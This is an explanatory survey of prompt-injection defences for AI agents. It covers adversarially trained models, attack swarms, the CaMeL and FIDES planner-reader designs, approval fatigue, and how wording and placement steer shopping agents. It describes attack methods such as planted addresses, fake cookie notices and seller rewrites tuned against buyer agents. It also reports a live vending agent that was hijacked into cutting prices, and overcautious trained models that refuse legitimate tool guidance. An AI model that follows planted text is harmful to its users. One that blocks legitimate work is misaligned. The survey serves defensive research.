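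This target also avoids a side effect of earlier training methods, which can make a model less likely to act on anything in a tool output. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password, which requires a verification code that the agent can look up. The original model finds the code and changes the password, but a model trained with an earlier method stops and asks the user for the code. RAISED therefore includes many tasks that require the agent to follow legitimate guidance from a tool.

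The table compares RAISED with SecAlign++ on the small open model Gemma-4-12B. SecAlign++ is the training method behind Meta-SecAlign. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow instructions from outside sources.

| | No defence | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDyn | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
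| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDyn | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |

RAISED resists attacks as well as the older method does, while reducing performance on ordinary work much less. The smaller reduction matters because a developer can always lower the attack success rate by making the model worse. When Dhouib and colleagues trained another model, Nemotron, with SecAlign++ for twice as long, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

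All these attacks were static, meaning that nobody adjusted them to the defended model. Dhouib and colleagues also ran PISmith, a program that learns to attack a particular model, but for most models and defences it never had a success to learn from. They explicitly do not count this as evidence of robustness, and they limit their claims to static attacks. They are right to do so, because Meta-SecAlign also had an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo before the retest. Training brings the two distributions together only on average over the planted texts in the training data, and an attacker will look for the text on which they differ most.

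### Training against an attacker that learns

A developer can bring training closer to the worst case by having an attacker search for new weaknesses as the model improves. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, starting from the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can plant text several times during a task and revise it after seeing how the agent reacted. The defender scores 1 for finishing the user's task safely, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 if the attack succeeds. Each side also practises against earlier versions of the other, so the defender doesn't forget how to resist old attacks.

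The researchers also trained versions of the defender on fixed attacks alone. The better one cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 31.0% of the time, compared with 41.3% before training. Training the attacker and defender together reduced the adaptive rate only to 25.8%. The largest gain came from a final stage, in which the defender learned from records of stronger models finishing their tasks safely under attack. This stage cut the adaptive rate to 0.2% and raised the share of tasks finished safely from 54.8% to 76.2%. The attacker in this comparison could adapt its text during a task, but its weights stayed fixed, so it could not learn the final defender's weaknesses over many tasks.

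At least one method in this group, from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), does not let the attacker respond to the defender. It generates its training attacks against a frozen, undefended model and trains the defender afterwards.

OpenAI has done such training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trained against many defenders at once, because an attacker with only one opponent tended to settle on a narrow kind of attack. OpenAI then used the model's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the public hijacking competition, compared with 13% for human participants. Against GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of its attempts in those scenarios succeeded.

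GPT-5.6's other results again depended heavily on the test. It resisted every attack in the fixed set that people wrote for the competition. On the harder attacks and unfamiliar settings that OpenAI kept out of its training, it resisted just over 50% to 89%. Gong and colleagues' small-error instructions also worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in a third of tasks, though it ran with little or no extended reasoning. A model trained against an attacker that tries to steal data or run harmful commands may never learn to resist an instruction to make a total slightly wrong.

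An attacker's strength matters as much as its ability to adapt. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of a model share notes while they searched for text that would make an agent call an irrelevant tool. The tool call was usually harmless, so the agent could not resist just by recognising a dangerous action. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.

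| Agent's model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 queries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Testing Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attacker would have given a rate of zero, even though that attacker adapts. Anthropic's results with its stronger attacker showed the same pattern. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model, so these figures are for the models alone, not Google's products.

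### How much probing real attackers can do

Defenders, including Anthropic when discussing its own tests, reply that few real attackers can query their target hundreds of times and see every response. The sender of a malicious email usually learns nothing unless the attack works. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) adds that an attacker who plants text can't control whether or when an agent reads it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their test overstates how often real attacks would succeed, because it leaves out the protections around the model.

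Experiments partly support this reply. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested attackers that revise their text over several rounds, and the first round alone succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. Most attempts in Nasr and colleagues' competition also failed, and no more than 2.4% succeeded against MELON on any model. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside protections switched on, and broke 6 of 80 scenarios with a budget of 25 queries.

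Google searched an archive of public web pages for planted instructions aimed at AI systems. It found mostly experiments and pranks by individual site owners, none of which used the advanced methods in recent research, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Simple filters would probably stop many of these attacks, and Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But Google searched for known patterns, SecurityWeek notes, so it could easily have missed new ones. The scan also covered only public pages, and a targeted attack would be more likely to arrive in a private email.

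As with Anthropic's tests, the reply is weaker when an attacker can practise elsewhere. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attack GPT-Red developed in the simulation also worked on the live agent, which cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. The simulation closely resembled the real system, and an outsider may not have one as accurate. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) studies a more restricted attacker, who learns general strategies from earlier attacks and then gets a single attempt with no feedback.

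Three of the four filters in the retest are published models, so an attacker can download them and practise attacks on them. A company's own rules and tools are harder to copy, so a limit on probing protects a private check, such as a comparison with the company's payment records, better than it protects a filter that thousands of companies share.

An attacker gains much less from searching for better wording if the text can't change which actions the agent takes. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do.

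## CaMeL: a design that assumes the model will be steered

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. It assumes that an attacker can steer any model that reads untrusted input, and uses ordinary software to limit what the steered model can do. Filters and training instead try to stop a model from following planted text. The CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, adapts older methods from computer security, such as recording where each piece of data came from.

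### A planner and a reader

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes an assistant with two language models. The planner takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The reader handles untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores the reader's output in a named slot, and the planner can have the software show the slot's contents to the user without seeing them itself. If an email contains an instruction to delete the user's mailbox, the reader may well try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything.

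Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this proposal, which Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Planted text can change the values that the agent's actions use, even though it can't choose the actions. If the planner needs Bob's email address and the reader has to find it in a document, planted text can make the reader return the attacker's address.

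### One request, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues illustrate the gap with a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. If several people can edit the notes, the agent has to treat them as untrusted.

The planner reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It then writes a program in a restricted version of Python, before any model has read the notes. In simplified form, the program might be:

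```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
name    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes, Text)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes, EmailAddress)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes, tags them with their source, and passes them to the reader. The reader must answer in the format the program specifies, so the third line can produce only an email address. Because both answers come from the notes, the interpreter tags them as untrusted too. It tags the file with a list of the people who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.

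Before every action, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy is a short function that takes the action, its values and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for sending email might require the recipient to be a known contact who already has permission to read the attachment. Bob meets this condition, so the email goes out. If the address is unfamiliar, the agent can ask the user for approval.

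The table shows what happens if someone adds a line to the notes and the reader believes it every time.

| Planted line | Two models, no tags | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every file in the drive | No files deleted | No files deleted |
| Bob's address has changed to the attacker's | Attacker gets the document | Policy stops the email |
| Bob asked for an outdated draft | Bob gets the wrong file | Bob gets the wrong file |

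### What the guarantee covers

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted text cannot manipulate the values those functions receive. Using two models provides control-flow integrity because the planner never reads the attacker's text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that reaches the reader model can only alter the value of a variable. CaMeL's policies restrict which values can reach which actions.

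This protection does not depend on how often the reader fails. Let r be the probability that planted text steers the reader, and s the probability that the software then lets a forbidden action through:

P(planted text causes a forbidden action) = r × s

Filters and better training reduce r, but a stronger attacker can raise it again, as Anthropic found with Opus 5. CaMeL aims to make s zero, which would make the product zero even if r is 100%. Repeated attempts wouldn't help the attacker either, since 1 − (1 − 0)^N is zero for any N.

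For s to be zero, the interpreter must work correctly, the policy must cover the action, and the tags must be accurate. CaMeL also trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker can phish an employee into pasting a malicious prompt, which the planner would treat as the user's own words. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* argues that real deployments are likely to fail when tags are first assigned, because someone has to decide which email header, web page or other agent counts as trusted.

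CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover accidental errors. If the planner misreads "Bob" as "Rob" and Rob is allowed to read the file, the interpreter will send it to Rob. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such designs can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on a model's own mistakes. Voting and retries work better for the planner than for the reader, though, because an attacker who writes only the notes cannot give every planner the same false information.

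Some indirect leaks also get past the tags. Tallam and Miller describe a program that fetches a harmless web page *n* times, where *n* is a secret number. No request contains the number, but the page's owner can learn it by counting them. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two indirect leaks, known as side channels, against their own system, one of which used error messages. FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, also blocks only direct flows of secret data. The FIDES paper, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), explains that blocking indirect flows too would in effect stop an agent from making any publicly visible change after it had read something secret.

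### Tasks completed and tokens used

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, and no injections of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. The same agent without a defence solved 84%, so CaMeL lost about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do. Tallam and Miller quote an older completion rate of 67%.

CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. It can also take longer, because each document may need its own call to the reader. Tallam and Miller estimate that a task involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They report that reusing plans for common requests, and replacing the reader with conventional software for documents with a fixed format, cut tokens and delay by up to half in their internal tests.

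Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the reader can be a smaller, cheaper model than the planner. It could also run on the user's own computer, and then the company that supplies the planner would never see the user's emails or files.

### Someone has to write the policies

A company with hundreds of tools needs policies for all of them, and has to revise them as tools and staff change. Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules, much like the configuration problems in large software systems. Willison writes that he has trouble thinking through security policies after two decades in the field, so he worries about any system that requires ordinary users to do it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES hold only relative to rules that someone specified in advance.

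If a language model writes the rules, an attacker may be able to influence it. Progent, another design that checks each tool call from outside the agent, has a model write the rules and update them during the task. LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, tested Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule-writer. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. LaunchSafe then planted text that presented the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, so that the rule-writer would permit it. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

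That result is encouraging, but it comes from one hand-written attack on a weak agent, and the researchers suspect that the attack's gentler wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

Rules also work poorly when the same action is legitimate in one context and harmful in another. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a blocked flow of information looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules in response will block legitimate flows. For example, a company may want its agent to send a contract to a new outside lawyer, whose address first appears in an email. A strict rule would stop this, while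 a rule that accepts new lawyers would let an attacker pose as one. CaMeL can ask the user in such cases, so the argument doesn't defeat its guarantee, but it suggests that no set of automatic rules will get every case right.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program in advance. This works for "send Bob the document", where the request makes the steps clear, but it works badly for "do the tasks on my to-do list", because nobody can know which tools the agent needs until something reads the list.

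FIDES handles more of these tasks by letting its planner choose one action at a time. The software shows the planner trusted tool results but replaces untrusted ones with variable names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or it can open the variable. Once the planner opens one, the software treats everything the planner produces as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

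The planner can also ask a reader a question with a restricted set of answers. Suppose the user wants the agent to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The reader answers yes or no, and only that answer reaches the planner. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the details into a hidden variable and passes the variable to the calendar tool. An attacker can still turn a no into a yes and create an unwanted event, but can't use the answer to introduce a new instruction. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so ten answers give the attacker at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to choose from.

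Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES's hidden variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open a variable containing an injection and continue. With policy checks added, none succeeded. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Environment | No defence | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
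|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the undefended agent 84%. Some of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or opening variables unnecessarily, and a better model reduces these. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

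AgentDojo may understate the problem, because most of its tasks are predictable. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) find that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that about 20 depend on data the agent reads, but a planner can allow for some of those by writing both branches in advance. Li and colleagues therefore built 60 longer tasks that all require new planning and contain at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. They report that the share of tasks completed fell severely with CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan. Filters did no better, since some blocked the helpful instructions and agents using them completed almost nothing.

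Agents that operate a desktop are an even harder case, because the correct place to click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers, had the planner write a large program in advance, with a branch for each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models and improved the results of some small open models by up to 19%.

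### Approvals and tired users

When a policy denies an action, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it. This keeps the agent useful, but people who see many requests start to approve them without reading them. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. An attacker who can trigger a request and knows that the user usually approves can get around the policy.

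Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, answer this objection by noting that many commercial agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, so an agent that can prove some of its actions safe should ask less often. They consider it unfair to compare a secure agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that in effect has permission for everything. They measured how many approvals agents running on o3-mini would need for the AgentDojo tasks they completed, and what share of tasks the agents could finish without any.

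| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks finished with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a policy check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES. It gives the planner the policies in advance, so the planner can look for a route that doesn't break them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text once instead of approving each action that follows from it, so a harmless email listing ten tasks leads to one question instead of ten.

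Fewer requests should mean less fatigue, but Kolluri and colleagues only counted requests and assumed that the user would answer correctly, without testing how carefully people read them. Endorsement also makes each answer matter more, because a user who endorses an email with an instruction planted in its last paragraph also makes that instruction trusted. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work, and note that an attacker may try to manipulate what the user sees.

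### False values that the policy permits

The invoice agent shows what CaMeL leaves to the policy's author. If the planner's program has the reader extract the total from each invoice and then pays the supplier's account on file, small print with a false total can change the amount paid. The tags can't distinguish a false amount from an honest one, because both come from the supplier. An example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues, which forbids a payment if untrusted text influenced the recipient or the amount, would block the fraudulent payment and every honest one. A policy that accepts the supplier's figure would let the false total through, along with small errors like the ones Gong and colleagues planted.

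Here too the company needs a second source, such as a purchase order that sets a maximum. CaMeL can enforce that maximum whatever the invoice contains, but someone has to think of the rule and keep the purchase orders up to date.

Foerster and colleagues use the term branch steering for attacks in which a false value determines which branch of the program runs. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the program reached its standard step for closing cookie notices, the reader supplied the position of the fake one, and the click led to the attacker's site. The program ran exactly as the planner wrote it. Policies help little here because, unlike "send email", a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the reader's answer. They devised attacks against both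 checks and conclude that any defence against branch steering on a desktop will be probabilistic.

CaMeL also isn't designed to protect text that the agent only shows to a person. Costa and colleagues note that an email can make the reader return an empty summary, which the agent would send on as usual. A summary could also repeat a planted request, and the user might carry it out. A product page can also persuade an agent by describing the product attractively, without breaking any policy.

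### Checking the plan early, or with another model

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so an agent may finish most of a task before learning that the last step is forbidden. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every order in which the steps could happen, then uses a conventional verification tool to search the map for violations. If a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can reject a program that lacks the approval step. It then describes the violation to the planner, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules that are hard to express as checks on single actions, such as a rule that every incident ticket must eventually be closed. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs.

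*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model as the checker. An ordinary agent reads everything and proposes actions, and a second model audits each one. The auditor receives the user's request, the proposed action and a short record of earlier steps, but not the untrusted text itself. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. If a check fails, the auditor returns the reason and the agent proposes a corrected action.

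Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time against AgentVisor, and agents completed only 1.45 percentage points fewer tasks than without a defence. Tasks took about 1.4 times as long when nobody attacked. Both effects are much smaller than with FIDES, but 0.65% is a measured rate and AgentVisor offers no guarantee. Its auditor is a model that can make mistakes, and the attacker can influence the details of the action it reads. The software also runs the corrected action without a second audit. Ying and colleagues used only hand-written attacks, including some aimed at the auditor, so their result has the same weakness as the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues later overturned.

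AgentVisor lowers s in the formula without making it zero. An operator could reasonably combine the two, using fixed rules for payments and outgoing data and a model to audit actions that nobody can write a good rule for.

### Planning for injections that succeed

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that organisations plan for some injections to succeed. He advises developers to estimate the possible damage by considering what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to rely mainly on safeguards that don't use a language model. He cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on this approach.

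David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, while the invoice agent reads a supplier's invoice, it should be able to submit a bill, as the supplier can, but not change bank details or search the company's mailbox. FIDES enforces a version of this rule when its planner opens an untrusted variable.

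He recommends logging failed tool calls as well, because attackers usually have to refine their text and the failures may reveal them early. The actions CaMeL denies could also reveal attackers, though honest documents will cause some of the denials. He suggests that a language model may be unsuitable if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The main objection to this advice is that it makes agents much less useful. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all current defences are far from ready for real use, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed rules in designs like theirs can lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. A company that agrees with Anthropic that low attack rates are good enough may see little reason to accept this loss.

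How much CaMeL limits an agent depends largely on the task. Paying invoices involves the same few steps every month, so a planner can write the program without reading the invoices, and a mistake costs money. An agent that researches an unfamiliar subject on the web has to change course constantly, so a fixed plan would severely limit it. But it may not need to send email or spend money, and if it can't do either, a successful injection can do much less harm.

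## Shopping agents and product pages written to be chosen

A seller can influence a shopping agent without planting an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy headphones for under £150, and one product page includes the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers". The sentence may be true, but it can still raise the chance that the agent buys that pair.

### Order and wording still move recent models

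Recognising a sales trick doesn't always protect a model from it. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ranking beauty products. One cleanser's listing claimed to be free of "Micro-Encapsulated Retinoid-X", and a fabricated search result favoured products with that claim. The model identified the search result as fabricated, called the claim a manipulation attempt and said it would disregard it. It still ranked the cleanser second, while the same listing without the claim came fifth. This is a single published output, so it doesn't show how often a claim affects a model's ranking after the model has rejected it.

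The order in which an agent reads information can also affect its answers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models a page of search results in which some documents supported the right answer to a question and others supported a wrong one. Swapping the order of the right and wrong documents shifted the answers of nine models by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth model had too many missing responses to judge. When the researchers supplied all the documents in full at the start, they detected an order effect in only one model.

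Agents that search for themselves often stop before reading everything, which probably explains much of this difference. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the trials where it never opened the document supporting the right one, and in none of the 58 trials where it opened that document. The model chose what to open, so the two groups of trials may differ in other ways.

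In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma compared 7,000 shopping sessions by agents running on five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but the effect was smaller, and they were least likely to inspect those in the middle of the list.

Researchers disagree about whether agents are easier to sway than people. The MIT Media Lab tested agents on product order, price, ratings and persuasive messages, and reported that they were far more susceptible than humans. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that when the order was random, most models showed little position bias and humans showed more. The tasks differ, so low bias on one is weak evidence of low bias on another.

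### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more an agent will pay because of one sentence. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They raised that product's price in steps of a few percent until the model recommended it only half the time. They call the premium at this point the sentence's price-equivalent. Each product appeared first and carried the sentence equally often.

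The full study has 113,472 trials. The table gives the price-equivalent of each of six sentences for headphones, as a percentage of the product's price. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Sentence added to one product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best-selling, chosen by over 10,000 | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
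| #1 best-selling, chosen by over 100,000 | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

For GPT-4o, the claim about 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A simpler test that counts how often the model picks the product at equal prices would have missed much of the difference between additions. GPT-4o picked the product in at least 95% of such trials for each of six additions, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

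A model can also have a low figure because it is sensitive to price, even if the sentence affects its choices. Claude Sonnet favored products with expert recommendations when prices were equal but stopped choosing them once they cost slightly more. The text models in this study are now old, and it used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that each model responds to different sentences.

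### A simulated shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out which features of a listing make agents buy. The agent picks one product from a page of eight. Between trials, the program shuffles the products' positions and randomly changes their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, which are "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the platform's endorsement) and a low-stock notice. Because these changes are random, a difference in how often the agent picks a product must come from the feature and not from the product's quality.

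The researchers summarise the choices with a standard model from economics, the conditional logit. It gives each product a score U, which adds up the effects of its features, and the probability that the agent picks product j is:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (the sum of exp(U_k) over all products k on the page)

If a feature adds β to the score, it multiplies the odds of being picked by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick label added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. This would raise a product's chance of being picked from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24%. The table shows how each change would affect a product that starts at 10%.

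| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The last row of the table follows from the price effects in the study. All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would, but raising a product's rating by 0.1 helped it more than cutting its price by 10%. Moving a product from the second row of the page to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only about a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best place on the page also varied. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time at the bottom right and five times as often in the middle of the top row, but the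 top left corner gave only half that increase.

These models are also old. In a later poster, the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) reports effects in the same directions for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Model updates can still move demand sharply from one product to another, even if no seller changes anything.

The researchers then tested how a seller might respond. For each product category, a buying agent shopped 200 times with the products in random positions. The researchers chose one product and gave a second model that product's features, a screenshot of the page and every product's market share. The second model rewrote the product's description to appeal to the buying agent, under instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The buying agent then shopped another 200 times with the new description.

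The rewritten product gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change was not statistically significant in 75% of the combinations of category and model. The significant changes included some large gains, such as 15.4 points for a brand of toilet paper with Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1.

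The rewrites with statistically insignificant results may still have worked. For a product with a market share of about one in eight, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 3 percentage points between two sets of 200 trials, so the experiment would usually miss a true gain of 5 points. The seller's model also made only one attempt, while a real seller could keep testing new descriptions.

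### How a bias becomes a lever

Suppose an agent choosing among ten comparable kettles would pick each one 10% of the time if their descriptions were alike. The agent slightly prefers capacities given in cups to those given in litres, so it picks a kettle described in cups 15% of the time when the other nine use litres. This preference does little harm if sellers choose between cups and litres for reasons unrelated to quality. Kettles described in cups are then no worse on average than the others, so the agent's mistakes favour good and bad products equally often.

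Now suppose one seller measures the preference by copying many listings into a mock shop and simulating 700 purchases with each wording. The seller sees about 70 sales with litres and 105 with cups, a difference nearly three times what chance typically produces. At a penny per simulated purchase, the test costs £14. If agents buy 100,000 kettles a month, changing the wording from litres to cups raises the seller's monthly sales from 10,000 to 15,000.

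The seller can also use the advantage to charge more. Going from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 1.59. With the price sensitivity that Allouah and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4, the seller could raise the price of the same kettle by about 33%, from £30 to £40, and still sell 10,000.

If all ten sellers switch to cups, each again has a 10% chance of being chosen, but a seller who then returned to litres alone would have a chance of only about 6.5%. Buecheler and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem with web pages that try to manipulate AI search assistants, where recommendation rates fall for all products as more sellers use such pages.

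Testing many wordings gives a seller a larger advantage. If the effects of 20 wordings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, an average rewording gains nothing, but the best of the 20 gains 5.6 points on average. The gain from a real test would be somewhat smaller, because noise would sometimes make it pick the wrong winner. An agent's failure rate on ordinary input differs from its failure rate on attacker-chosen input in the same way. Buecheler and colleagues found a gap between average and best wordings when they scored nine sentences, picked the best and retested it on fresh trials. Its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points higher than the average of the nine.

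Majority voting makes the problem slightly worse. If an agent picks one of two products 55% of the time because of the wording on its product page, the majority of five runs picks it 59% of the time.

Tools for this kind of testing already exist. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) describes a system that tells sellers how often their products appear in AI recommendations and what to change. A University of Illinois guide, *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, describes the text that an AI search engine retrieves as a means of influence that the seller controls. The platform also has influence because it determines the order and labels of products. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) treats position and endorsement as biases that both platforms and sellers can exploit.

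### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulates markets in which agents represent both buyers and sellers. The markets are for restaurant meals and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The customer gets full value from an order that includes every requested item and amenity, and none from any other order. The researchers subtract the price paid from this value and add up the results over all customers.

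When the search gave the customers' agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Most models did worse with more results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut the total by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

To test manipulation, the researchers added different kinds of text to a business's description.

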